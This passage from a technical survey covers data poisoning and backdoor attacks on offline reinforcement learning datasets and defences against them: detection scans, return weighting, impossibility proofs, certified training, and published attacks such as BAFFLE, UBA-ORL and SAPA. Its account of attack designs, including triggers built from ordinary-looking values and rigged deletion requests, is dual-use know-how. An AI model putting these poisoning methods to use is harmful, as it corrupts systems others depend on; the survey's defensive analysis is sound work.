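With the scores in the table and 100 as the best score, this gives about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for Half-Cheetah's medium-expert data. The calculation requires running the policies in the environment, so a defender who has only the data file can't do it.

### Harmless errors and harmful data

A scan may correctly find false rewards that hardly affect the policy. Reward tampering can still be harmful. Zero, random and negated rewards are crude changes not designed to produce a particular behaviour, but an attacker can choose rewards that favour a specific action. Correct rewards also matter most in mixed-quality data, because training relies on them to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and a low-reward scan is least useful there.

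Training data can also do harm when every reward is correct. Imitation learning does not use rewards, so a policy trained this way will copy altered actions. Li and colleagues warn that offline training can go wrong even with correct rewards when the data mainly covers behaviour the user does not want, and that relabelling the rewards cannot easily correct this bias.

A large amount of honest but poor data can hold a policy back in the same way. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions keep it close to good and bad actions alike. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023) give the example of driving data from mostly average drivers and a few very good ones. They found that when weak runs dominate a dataset, leading algorithms do not improve much on its average return. To address this, they learn a weight for each transition, so that the policy stays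 close mainly to the good behaviour. They choose the weights to maximise the weighted average of the recorded rewards, while requiring that the weighted data could have come from a single policy.

### Keeping or favouring the best runs

A simpler remedy is to train only on the runs with the highest returns. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested imitation of the top 10%, 25% and 40% of the data, ranked by return. With plenty of data, this matched or beat more complex offline algorithms, but finding the best percentage required testing the resulting policies in the environment. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that imitation did best with the top 20–40%. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) still uses the method as a baseline, keeping only successful runs or, where success is a matter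 of degree, the top 10%.

The trajectory-weighting study by Hong, Agrawal and colleagues keeps all the runs but samples the better ones more often. If G is a run's return, rescaled so that the worst run in the dataset has 0 and the best has 1, the weight of the run is proportional to:

exp(G / α)

A smaller α gives the best runs more weight relative to the others. With α = 0.1, which the researchers used for two of their algorithms, the best run has about 22,000 times the weight of the worst. A second version subtracts the behaviour policy's usual return from the same starting state, so that a run does not gain weight just for starting in a lucky position.

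The experiments tested both versions on data from a random policy mixed with small amounts of good data. The table shows the imitation scores on Half-Cheetah when the good data is expert data.

| Share of expert data | All runs equally | Top 10% only | Weighted by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 2 | 77 | 76 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 92 |
| 100% | 92 | 70 | 92 |

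The top-10% filter worked very well when exactly 10% of the data came from the expert. With 1% expert data, about nine in ten of the runs it kept were random. With 50% or 100%, it kept only expert runs but discarded many equally useful ones, and the policy did worse than with no filter. Weighting by return improved imitation on 58 of the study's 62 datasets, while the top-10% filter improved it on 39.

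Weighting also helped the three offline algorithms in the study. When good runs made up 5–10% of the mixture, the algorithms with weighting matched ordinary training on a full expert dataset. The gain largely disappeared on the regular D4RL datasets, where good runs are less rare. The method's theory assumes that the same action always has the same result, but weighting still beat equal sampling in tests where the simulator replaced 10% of actions with random ones.

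### When low-return data is worth keeping

Discarding low-return data helps most when good runs are rare but numerous enough to show the whole task, and when the learner would otherwise copy the bad ones. It can hurt when the remaining runs cover too few situations. Hong and colleagues found that offline algorithms generally did better as a dataset's average return rose, up to a point after which performance fell. They suspect that the datasets above that point covered too few states and actions.

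A run with a low return may also contain part of a good route. Suppose a warehouse file holds three runs. In the first, the robot climbs the ramp for a reward of −1 and then breaks down. In the second, it starts on the ramp and delivers its parcel, for a discounted return of 9. The third is the corridor run, with a return of 2.8. A learner can combine the first two runs to calculate the value of climbing as −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. But the average return is 3.6, so a filter that keeps only above-average runs leaves just the second and removes every record of how to leave the dock.

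Fu and colleagues call this combination of partial runs "stitching" and designed some D4RL tasks to require it. In one of their kitchen datasets, a robot arm performs various subtasks but never completes the full task in a single run, so a filter that kept only complete successes would delete all the data.

Failed attempts can also teach a learner what to avoid. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) contrasts filters, which mainly supply cleaner examples to imitate, with offline reinforcement learning, which can learn values from both successes and failures. In a 2026 cross-embodiment study of robot datasets, offline reinforcement learning tended to beat imitation when suboptimal data was plentiful. The algorithm can give less weight to actions with low estimated advantages and still learn from the useful parts of weak runs.

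Scoring whole trajectories is too coarse for this purpose. The sample filter by Chen and colleagues applies the result for a trajectory to every transition in it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) observes that one trajectory can contain good decisions in some phases and bad ones in others, so weights for whole trajectories can still pass bad decisions on to the policy. A tampered step would likewise be treated as good if the rest of its trajectory were excellent.

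Filtering single transitions can work when the dataset has a separate label for the problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a recorded safety cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The policies performed about as well as those from specialised safety methods on most tasks, but they far exceeded the cost limit on tasks that required moving in a circle. This filter depends on correct cost labels.

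### Inflated returns

As in the tampered warehouse file, filters and weights based on returns favour any run whose recorded rewards are too high. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 Half-Cheetah runs, 10 from an expert and 990 from a random policy, and false rewards raise the return of one random run to the expert level. If the learner samples all runs equally, this run supplies 0.1% of the training data. A top-10% filter raises its share to 1%. With return weighting and α = 0.1, its share is about 9%, the same as each expert run's and more than that of all the honest random runs combined.

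The effect is stronger if the false return is higher than any honest one. If the false run's recorded return is twice the expert level, it becomes the new maximum, and the expert runs fall to 0.5 on the rescaled range. The false run then supplies about 90% of the training data. Such an extreme value is easy to notice, but only if someone checks for unusually high returns as well as low ones.

More elaborate measures of quality have the same problem if they also rely on the recorded rewards. The transition weights in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* directly maximise a weighted average of those rewards. Asadulaev and colleagues estimate a dataset's quality without training a policy, using a model of action values learned from the data. On D4RL's simulated robots, their measure correlates strongly with how well standard offline algorithms perform. It is therefore useful for choosing among honest datasets,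 but false rewards could distort it, as they distort a scan by advantage.

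## What can be proved about separating tampered from honest data

Each scan described so far misses some kind of tampering, and for some datasets it can be proved that no scan would catch all of it. If honest data from one environment can be identical to tampered data from another, every scan returns the same result for both. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) constructed such a case and calculated how much it reduces the learner's performance. Other researchers have found ways to limit the damage without identifying the tampered records.

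### The contamination model

The proof starts from a clean dataset of N transitions. An adversary inspects the whole dataset and replaces up to εN transitions, choosing any state, action, reward and next state for each. The learner receives only the modified dataset. The poisoning rate, meaning the fraction of transitions that are poisoned, is therefore at most ε.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this model from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate quantities such as averages when some of the sample is arbitrarily wrong. The model does not limit how false a replaced record can be, so any guarantee under it covers accidents as well as attacks. They measure the harm as the return of the best policy minus the return of the learned policy, both in the untampered environment.

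### Two environments with the same dataset

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is an environment and a way of tampering that cause a loss of order HSAε with probability at least 1/4. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The result holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner decides beforehand how to divide the data among states and actions.

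In an example with 10 states, 4 actions, 100,000 transitions and ε = 0.001, the adversary can change 100 records. The 40 state-action pairs average 2,500 records each, so at least one pair has 2,500 or fewer. For simplicity, we assume every pair has exactly 2,500.

All rewards are 0 or 1. One action, the steady one, gives a reward of 1 in 2% of attempts. Another, the disputed one, gives a reward of 1 in either 0% or 4% of attempts, depending on the environment. Everything else gives 0.

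| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady action pays | 2% of the time | 2% of the time |
| Disputed action pays | never | 4% of the time |
| Honest records of the disputed action | 2,500 zeros | about 2,400 zeros and 100 ones |
| Tampering | none | about 100 ones changed to zeros |
| Records the learner receives | 2,500 zeros | 2,500 zeros |

In environment 2, the tampered rows look exactly like honest failures. A scan that flags every zero reward would flag about 99,950 rows, including the 100 tampered ones, so its precision is 0.1%, no better than flagging at random. Scanning only the disputed action raises the precision to 4%, but nothing distinguishes the 100 tampered rows from the other 2,400 it flags. In environment 1, the same scan flags the same rows, and all of them are honest. Scans that use returns, advantages or TD errors have the same problem, because the dataset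 is the same in both environments.

The learner must still choose how often to take each action. Always taking the steady action is best in environment 1 but loses 0.02 per step in environment 2, while always taking the disputed action loses 0.02 per step in environment 1. Splitting the steps equally loses 0.01 per step in both, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. If an episode has 100 steps and the agent needs four of them to reach either action, the equal split loses 96 × 0.01 = 0.96. That is half of the best possible return in environment 1 (1.92) and a quarter of it in environment 2 (3.84). The formula HSAε gives the right order but omits a constant factor of about a quarter, so its value here is 4.

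With exactly 100 edits, the adversary can erase all the disputed action's rewards about half the time, because there may be more than 100 of them. With 130 edits, it could do so more than 99% of the time.

Tampering that raises rewards works equally well. Changing 100 zeros to ones among 2,500 records raises the average reward by 0.04, and a learner cannot tell whether the action is really that good. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses the same kind of proof for a simpler case, with one state and one action. Its two environments have different true action values, but after corruption their rewards have the same distribution.

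### Coverage

The adversary in the example changes only 0.1% of the dataset but 4% of the records for the disputed action, because the learner has to estimate 40 separate averages and the adversary can concentrate all its edits on one. With 1,000 state-action pairs and 100 records for each, the same 100 edits could rewrite every record for one pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once the number of pairs reaches 1/ε.

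Collecting more data the same way does not help if the poisoning rate stays constant. Ten times as much data would give 25,000 records of the disputed action, but the adversary could then make 1,000 edits. An online agent, however, can dilute the tampering by trying the disputed action more often.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit when the data covers every state and action. It estimates action values backwards from the last step, using a form of regression that tolerates some arbitrary errors. It doesn't need to identify the errors. If ξ is the smallest share of the data that any state-action pair has, the part of the loss that remains with unlimited data is at most of order:

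(σ + H) × H² × ε / ξ

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards. In the example, ξ is 1/40, so ε/ξ is 0.04, the share of the disputed action's records that the adversary can change. The guarantee is useful only if ε is smaller than ξ, but the algorithm does not need either number as an input.

Real datasets rarely cover every action, so Zhang and colleagues also consider data that covers at least one good policy. They measure this coverage with κ, the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data. Their algorithm penalizes the values of poorly covered actions, and its loss grows with √(κε) instead of ε/ξ. The square root makes a large difference when ε is small. At ε = 0.001, √ε is about 0.032, or 32 times ε.

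Nobody has shown that the square root is necessary. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) has the same dependence on √ε and notes that it appears in several other settings. The known lower bounds grow only in proportion to ε and apply to data with full coverage, so it remains open whether weaker coverage makes a larger loss unavoidable.

### An unknown poisoning rate

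The algorithm needs ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set the penalty for partial coverage. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without this information in general. Their example has a single decision between two actions, each with a reward of 0 or 1.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 records of action 1, with an average reward of 0.6, and 9,000 records of action 2, with an average of 0.5. If the data is clean, action 1 is better. But the same dataset would result if action 1 really averaged 0.4 and an adversary changed 200 of its zeros to ones, a poisoning rate of only 2%.

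An algorithm that finds the best action on clean data when it has enough records must choose action 1. It then loses 0.1 per decision if the data has been tampered with. Choosing action 2 loses the same amount if the data is clean. If action 1 is rarer and makes up only a share ε of the dataset, the adversary can rewrite all its records, and the loss rises to 0.5.

In the tampered case, the better action has 90% of the records, so good coverage of the best action does not protect the learner. A low-reward scan does not help either, because the 400 remaining zeros for action 1 are all honest, and deleting every zero in the dataset would give both actions an average reward of 1.

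A defender therefore has to assume a poisoning rate or get evidence about it from elsewhere. Assuming too low a rate leaves the policy exposed to poisoning, and the defender will reject actions that really are better if the assumed rate is too high.

### Weighting records by uncertainty

Uncertainty weighting can limit the damage from tampering by reducing the influence of records that have little other data to support them. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* develops the theory of this method. It measures corruption by ζ, the total amount by which the adversary's changes to rewards and next states shift the learner's targets. Many small changes can therefore count as much as a few large ones.

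In ordinary regression, the learner minimises the sum of squared errors over all records. Uncertainty weighting divides each record's squared error by:

max(1, uncertainty / α)

A record's uncertainty is high if two value functions can be nearly equal on the rest of the dataset but still differ on that record. When the learner keeps a separate value for each state-action pair, the uncertainty is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of records for that pair. The constant α controls how much the method down-weights uncertain records.

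With α = 0.1, a pair with 2,500 records has an uncertainty of 0.02, so its records keep their full weight. A pair with four records has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the method first divides its records' squared errors by 5. This raises the pair's uncertainty, so the method recalculates the weights until none changes by more than a factor of two. Ignoring a small stabilising constant, the divisor rises from 5 to about 11 and then 17, leaving each record with about 6% of its original weight.

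These weights depend on the states and actions but not on the recorded rewards, so an attacker who changes only rewards cannot make a record seem better supported. But the method reduces the weight of honest records of rare actions and gives full weight to tampered records of common ones. In the example with two environments, every pair has 2,500 records, so every record would keep its full weight with α = 0.1.

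If n is the number of episodes and C measures how well the data explores the environment, the loss is at most of order:

H × √(L / (C × n)) + ζ / (C × n)

L is the logarithm of a measure of how many different value functions the learner can represent. The first term appears even with clean data, and the second comes from corruption. The theory scales rewards so that no episode returns more than 1. With ζ = 10, n = 10,000 and C = 1/40, the corruption term is 0.04, ignoring constants. More data reduces this term if the total corruption stays fixed, but leaves it unchanged if the corruption grows in proportion to the data.

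The performance lost to corruption grows in proportion to ζ rather than its square root. The paper adapts a proof by Zhang and colleagues to show that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth when the value function is linear in known features. The simplified guarantee given here requires a dataset that covers the environment well, and the theory also requires knowing ζ to choose α. In a practical version with neural networks, the researchers tune α instead. Guaranteeing robustness when ζ is unknown remains an open problem.

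### Many features but few that matter

The lower bound means that a learner estimating values from d features has an unavoidable loss of order Hdε. This loss can be too large for the result to be useful when the data has many features, such as readings from thousands of sensors. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can be smaller if only a few of the features affect rewards and next states.

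The analysis assumes that an adversary changes a fraction ε of the trajectories and that the data covers one good policy. With s relevant features, the method's loss is of order H³√(κsε) once there is enough data. The earlier guarantee for this kind of coverage has d, the total number of features, in place of s. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and ε = 0.001, √(dε) is about 3.2, while √(sε) is 0.1. The method can therefore give a useful guarantee even when there are more features than trajectories.

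Because the learner does not know which features matter, an algorithm that penalises uncertain actions one at a time is safe only if its penalty allows for every possible small set of features. That makes the penalty too large to be useful. Tran and colleagues avoid this by alternating between cautiously estimating the current policy's total return and using that estimate to improve the policy. The estimate has to be cautious only for the start of the episode, not for every action.

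The better guarantee requires a search over sets of features that is impractical for large problems. With a faster form of regression, the loss grows with the fourth root of ε instead of the square root, so at ε = 0.001 the factor is 0.18 instead of 0.03. One step of the method still limits the number of features, and the researchers know no efficient way to solve that step without further assumptions about the data.

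### Partitioning the data and voting

The guarantees so far leave out constants, so they show how the loss grows but do not give a number for a particular policy. Certified training gives such a number by limiting how much any part of the dataset can influence the result.

COPA, the method of Wu and colleagues, divides the trajectories into separate groups, trains one policy on each group, and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a group based only on that trajectory's contents. Adding or removing one trajectory therefore changes only one group and at most one vote.

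Suppose that 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate. Adding or removing one trajectory changes at most one vote, which reduces the lead by at most two, so the decision is safe against K such changes if the lead is more than 2K. Here the lead is 20, so the decision can withstand nine changes, or four replacements, since COPA counts each replacement as two changes. The defender does not need to know which trajectories are false.

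The rule also works for a defender who has only the suspect dataset. If the lead is more than 2K and at most K changes separate that dataset from the clean one, training on the clean data would have led to the same action. But the number of groups limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies guarantees the same action for at most 24 changes, however large the dataset is. More groups raise the limit but leave less data to train each policy.

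The vote is close for some decisions, such as the last moment to hit the ball in Pong, so Wu and colleagues also tested voting over several recent steps. This improved the guarantees in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, where good actions tend to stay the same from one step to the next. In the brick-breaking game Breakout and a highway driving task, voting on each step separately was often better.

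COPA can also guarantee a minimum return. At each step, it finds all the actions that a given amount of tampering could cause, then follows each one to find the worst outcome. This requires an environment where the same action always has the same result. The number of possible paths grows so quickly that, according to Liu and colleagues, COPA could cover only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps in Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout.

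### Training with added noise

Liu and colleagues instead limit the influence of the data with differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If one record hardly affects the model, an attacker can't change the model much by altering that record.

During training, the method caps the size of each update to the policy and adds random noise. To protect against altered trajectories, it applies the cap to the whole contribution of each trajectory. The noise makes the trained policy random, and the mathematics of differential privacy limits how much r altered records can change the probability of any result. If the return is always between 0 and b, one form of the guarantee is:

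return with tampering ≥ e^(−η) × (return without tampering − b × δ)

Both returns are averages over the randomness of training and of the environment. The numbers η and δ describe how much the altered records can affect the return. They depend on r and the noise, and more noise makes them smaller. For example, suppose the return is 16 without tampering and can never exceed 30. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the return with tampering is at least 0.61 × (16 − 0.3), or about 9.5.

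Unlike COPA's search, this method works when outcomes are random and when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It still needs a fixed list of possible actions to give guarantees about single decisions. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies for each setting and combined them by vote. The table shows their results with a deep Q-network, one of their learning algorithms. The last column gives the average number of trajectories that could be altered without changing a given decision.

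| Game | Training | Return without tampering | Altered trajectories withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
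| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The loss in return from adding a guarantee varies a lot. In Freeway, even the lowest noise level reduced the return by 16%, but adding more noise greatly improved the guarantee with little further loss. In Breakout, the highest noise level reduced the return by 30%. At settings with similar returns, the noise method withstood almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout.

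In Freeway, Liu and colleagues guarantee that the whole policy's return falls by no more than 50% when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are tampered with, while COPA guarantees this only up to 0.008%. In Breakout, the limits are 2.05% for Liu and colleagues and 0.0075% for COPA.

These percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods. The Freeway dataset of Liu and colleagues has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. But 0.008% would be less than a tenth of a trajectory, so the COPA figure must refer to a larger dataset. COPA's guarantee also covers particular, shortened runs of the game, while the newer guarantee covers the average return over full-length runs. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as often only implicit. The table's comparison of single decisions is fairer and shows a smaller advantage.

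### What a certificate does not promise

A certificate guarantees that tampering would not have changed the policy much, but the policy may still be poor. For example, a driving policy that always brakes, whatever the training data, is unaffected by tampering but never moves the car. Certified training is therefore consistent with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, which concerns how far a policy falls short of the best one. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues compares two policies trained with the same noise, so a 50% fall would be in addition to any performance already lost to the noise.

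COPA's guarantee holds only up to a stated number of changed trajectories, so the defender has to judge whether an attacker could exceed that number. In Freeway the limit is 70, so an attacker who edits one row in each of 71 trajectories exceeds it. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee if an attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues offer separate guarantees for altered transitions, but these need a different training procedure.

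Guarantees about returns also require access to the environment. COPA has to follow the possible paths, and Liu and colleagues play each game 500 times to estimate the return without tampering. The guarantees from Liu and colleagues hold with a probability of at least 99.9%.

COPA's voting rule also works for an observation that contains a backdoor trigger, but its guaranteed return assumes a clean test environment. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a single guarantee that covers limited changes to both the training data and the test input. Its experiments use small-image classifiers, which make one prediction at a time, whereas a policy's early actions affect everything it observes later.

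## Traces that published attacks leave in the data

The proofs about separating tampered from honest data assume an adversary who can change records in any way. Published attacks make specific changes, which shift some statistics of a dataset but not others. None of the attacks described here relies on giving harmful actions low rewards.

### A backdoor built from ordinary values

In BAFFLE, the backdoor attack by Gong and colleagues, the attacker replaces 10% of the records. Each replacement has a trigger in the state, a harmful action and a raised reward. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on datasets for three simulated robots, with 1 to 2 million records each, and on 100,000 records from a driving simulator. They trained nine offline algorithms on each dataset.

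In the attack by Gong and colleagues, the altered values all look ordinary on their own. For the robots, the trigger is three speed readings set to their medians in the clean data. For the driving task, it is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 48-by-48 image. The reward is set to the 75th percentile of the clean rewards, which is high but not suspiciously high. Gong and colleagues replaced records instead of adding new ones because a larger file could alert developers, and picked the records at random so that the altered ones would not form a pattern.

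Without the trigger, agents trained on the tampered data did almost as well as agents trained on clean data. Their performance fell by 9.6% on Hopper, 0.3% on Half-Cheetah, 3.0% on Walker2d and 0.7% on the driving task, an average of 3.4%. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, performance fell by 63.2%, 53.9%, 64.7% and 47.4%, respectively. Twenty steps are 2% of a full robot run and about 10% of an average drive. These percentages use a scale on which a deliberately bad agent scores 0 and the best clean agent scores 1.

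The trigger does little harm by itself. When it appeared for one step in every 20, clean agents lost 3.3% of their performance and poisoned agents lost 27.4%. The attack can also work without the raised reward, since imitation learning, which ignores rewards, lost an average of 59.9% of its performance with the 20-step trigger.

Later experiments suggest that the damage depends on the set-up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UBA-ORL*, repeated BAFFLE with a different 10-step trigger, and returns fell by an average of 16.0% across six combinations of task and algorithm. Gong and colleagues' returns imply an average fall of about 44% for the same combinations and trigger length. The loss without the trigger can also exceed 3.4%. When Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, ran BAFFLE on another Hopper dataset, an agent trained with CQL had a return of 951 without any trigger, compared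 with about 2,000 for a normal agent, so ordinary testing would have shown that something was wrong.

### Repeated values and impossible movements

BAFFLE barely changes the summary statistics of the rewards. If the original rewards were normally distributed, the attack would raise their mean by 0.07 standard deviations and reduce their spread by 3%. A defender without a clean copy of the data could not tell that either one had changed.

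A repeated reward value is easier to see. In the Half-Cheetah dataset, 100,000 of the 1,000,000 records would have exactly the same reward. Untampered rewards there depend on speed and effort, so the same value should rarely occur twice if the file stores enough decimal places. Counting repeated values could therefore identify the tampered records almost perfectly. This is an inference from the attack's design, not an experimental result, and an attacker could easily hide the repetition by varying the raised rewards slightly. Counting is also useless in tasks such as Mountain Car, where untampered rewards repeat constantly.

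Without the repetition, a defender could still flag high rewards instead of low ones. Flagging every record from about the 75th percentile of reward upwards would catch nearly all the 100,000 tampered records, along with about 225,000 honest ones. The precision would be about 31%, roughly three times that of random flagging. But deleting the flagged records would also remove the quarter of the honest data with the highest rewards.

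The trigger causes a similar repetition in the state columns. Each median is a common value, but 100,000 records with the same three values at once would stand out. Small variations in the trigger might hide this repetition too. When Gong and colleagues added noise to the trigger while testing the trained agents, the average fall in performance hardly changed, from 31.0% to 30.4%. The agents therefore respond to approximate copies of the trigger, although this test did not vary the training records.

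Small variations would not make the altered state and action fit the next state. Gong and colleagues describe changes to the state, action and reward only, so the next state presumably still shows the result of the original action. Suppose a joint turns at 4 radians per second and the dataset has one record every 0.05 seconds, so the joint moves 0.2 radians between records. If the trigger replaces the speed with a median of 0, the joint appears to move 0.2 radians while its recorded speed is 0. The harmful action causes another mismatch, because the robot's recorded movement still follows from the original action.

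A defender could search for both mismatches with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Standard backdoor detectors, which examine the internal activity of a trained network, mostly missed BAFFLE's records.

### False rewards for true actions

The attack in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* changes only the rewards. It raises the rewards of actions similar to those of a poor policy and gives a fixed low reward to actions similar to those of good policies. A scan for low-reward actions can therefore find some of the tampered records, but those records contain the actions the defender wants the agent to learn.

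In the warehouse file, suppose an attacker changes the reward for delivering the parcel from 10 to −5 and the reward for dropping it in the collection box from 2 to 8. A threshold of −2 flags only the delivery. That flag is correct, so precision is 100%, but deleting the record removes the only delivery in the file and leaves the false reward of 8 in place. The defender would have to restore the true reward instead.

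Larger changes to rewards are easier to detect. In the main experiments, the total change was limited to the amount needed to reverse the signs of a random 30% of the rewards, and any single reward could change by up to twice the largest absolute reward in the dataset. A single change that large can push a reward outside the range of the original rewards, where a check of the highest and lowest values would find it. But the attack also worked when the limit on single rewards was halved. Under that limit, the largest reward can fall only to zero, an ordinary value in many datasets.

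Across six combinations of dataset and algorithm, the attack lowered the average D4RL score from 81 to 55, while reversing a random 30% of the rewards lowered it to 69. For CQL on Hopper's medium-replay data, however, random reversal did slightly more damage than the attack.

All the states, actions and next states remain true, so checking them against a model of the robot's movements would reveal no errors. The false rewards also follow a consistent rule, so the dataset could equally be an untampered one from an environment with different rewards, as in the two-environment proof.

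Reward changes matter less for sequence models such as Decision Transformer. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that they had a negligible effect on planting backdoors, and instead used an attack that edits the finished model, so no scan of the dataset could reveal it.

### True rewards for false states and actions

Other attacks do not change the rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in driving data that mostly shows straight roads. The attack shifts the states and actions in these sequences so that they resemble common behaviour. In most of the experiments, no entry changed by more than 5% of the largest entry in its state or action.

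The number of records stays the same, and the ranges and averages of the columns hardly change, but the number of rare sequences falls. A defender who has never seen the clean dataset does not know how many turns it should contain, and may mistake the shortage for a gap in the original data.

Rare sequences matter because small shortages of good actions in the dataset multiply over several steps. If a good policy takes each of five actions twice as often as the behaviour policy did, it produces the whole sequence 2⁵ = 32 times as often as it appears in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues show that the upper bound on errors in estimated action values can grow in the same way.

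Altering 1% of the data cut average returns by 83% across four tasks and four algorithms, and by 90% when the attacker used features from a trained network to identify the rare sequences. These effects are very large for such small edits, and the robot experiments used one fixed random seed, so the figures need independent replication. The theory also doesn't explain why imitation learning, which does not estimate action values, lost about as much performance as the other algorithms.

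*Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAPA, an attack that replaces actions without needing to know any rewards. SAPA uses only the states and actions to look for the actions that contribute most to a successful run. This makes it suitable for data such as logs of human driving, which often have no reward column to scan.

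If the dataset has rewards, SAPA leaves them unchanged, so a harmful action keeps the reward of the good action it replaced. That reward can be low. If SAPA replaced the climb up the warehouse ramp, the record would keep its reward of −1, and a threshold of 0 would flag it along with every unaltered climb.

Over six combinations of task and algorithm, SAPA lowered the average score from 100 to 24. Replacing randomly chosen actions lowered it to 41, which means much of the damage did not depend on finding the most important actions. The paper by He and colleagues reports no detection test and gives no poisoning rate, and without the rate the damage is hard to compare with that of other attacks. The trace to look for is an action that could not have led from the recorded state to the recorded next state.

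### Changes concentrated on large TD errors

Two technical reports from Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe attacks that concentrate the tampering on records with large TD errors, which have the most influence on a learner's value estimates. In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) make the size of each change proportional to the record's TD error. Their formulas explicitly include a change to the state but do not specify which other columns change.

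Qiu and colleagues name three robots but give results only for Walker2d, where the attack lowered CQL's return from 3,718 to between 681 and 2,693, depending on the settings. They claim in their abstract that the changes evade leading statistical and spectral detectors, but their experiments measure only returns, so the claim is untested. Concentrating the changes could help a defender, because the most heavily altered records would differ more from honest ones than if the changes were spread evenly.

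Zhao and colleagues insert a backdoor by altering the 5% of records with the largest TD errors, as measured with a model trained on the clean data. The trigger is a single state feature set to its 95th percentile, which is high but not extreme. They change the action within its usual range and leave the next state unchanged. According to the text, these records receive the maximum reward, but the algorithm listed in the same report uses the 75th percentile. The maximum would be much easier to notice in a count of repeated rewards.

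Zhao and colleagues say that their trigger preserves the distribution of the altered feature, but the design does not support this. Before the attack, 5% of the records are at or above the 95th percentile. If the feature's value is unrelated to the TD error, the share after the attack is 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%, almost double. In a dataset of 1,000,000 records, 50,000 would have exactly the same value. A range check would miss this, but a plot of how often each value occurs would show a spike.

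The trigger also weakens the feature's correlation with other features. Suppose two features follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. Fixing one at its 95th percentile in a random 5% of records lowers the correlation to about 0.82. A defender may not know the original correlation, but on a plot of the two features, the altered records would form a straight line across the cloud of unaltered ones.

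On Walker2d, the CQL agent's return was 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. When Zhao and colleagues altered a random 5% of the records instead, the return with the trigger was 2,972, so the choice of records made a large difference in this test. With the trigger every 20 steps, however, the main attack lowered the return only to 3,166.

A defender could examine records with large TD errors more closely, but genuine rare events also produce large errors, and training on the dataset may already have reduced the errors on the tampered records. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether any detector could find the tampered records.

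### Harmful and harmless records with the same reward

The UBA-ORL attack by Wang and colleagues uses two groups of tampered episodes. Both groups have the same trigger, and every step in both has a reward equal to the 75th percentile of the dataset's rewards. One group has harmful actions, while the other keeps the original, harmless ones. Scanning the rewards therefore cannot distinguish the groups at any threshold.

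The harmless group suppresses the backdoor during training by teaching the agent to act normally when the trigger appears. The attacker later asks the data's owner to delete that group, as a contributor might for privacy reasons. After retraining, nothing counteracts the harmful group. The two groups together made up 10% of the episodes in five of the six experiments and 15% in the sixth.

A 10-step trigger lowered returns by an average of 10.1% before the harmless group was deleted and 33.5% afterwards. Deleting the same number of clean episodes had a much smaller effect. On Hopper, for example, the trigger lowered one agent's return by 244 points after the clean episodes were deleted, compared with 934 points after the harmless group was deleted.

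The attack depends on a service that lets contributors delete a chosen batch of episodes and keep the rest of their data in the dataset. In one of the six experiments, the trigger lowered returns by 26.0% even before the deletion, although a tester would need to know the trigger to notice this.

The attack is much easier to detect in the data than in the agent's behaviour. Untampered rewards on these tasks vary from step to step, so an episode with the same reward at every step stands out. The trigger also holds six speed readings constant throughout each tampered episode, while the positions in the same records still change as they did in the original run. Measuring how much each column varies within an episode would reveal both patterns without a clean copy of the dataset.

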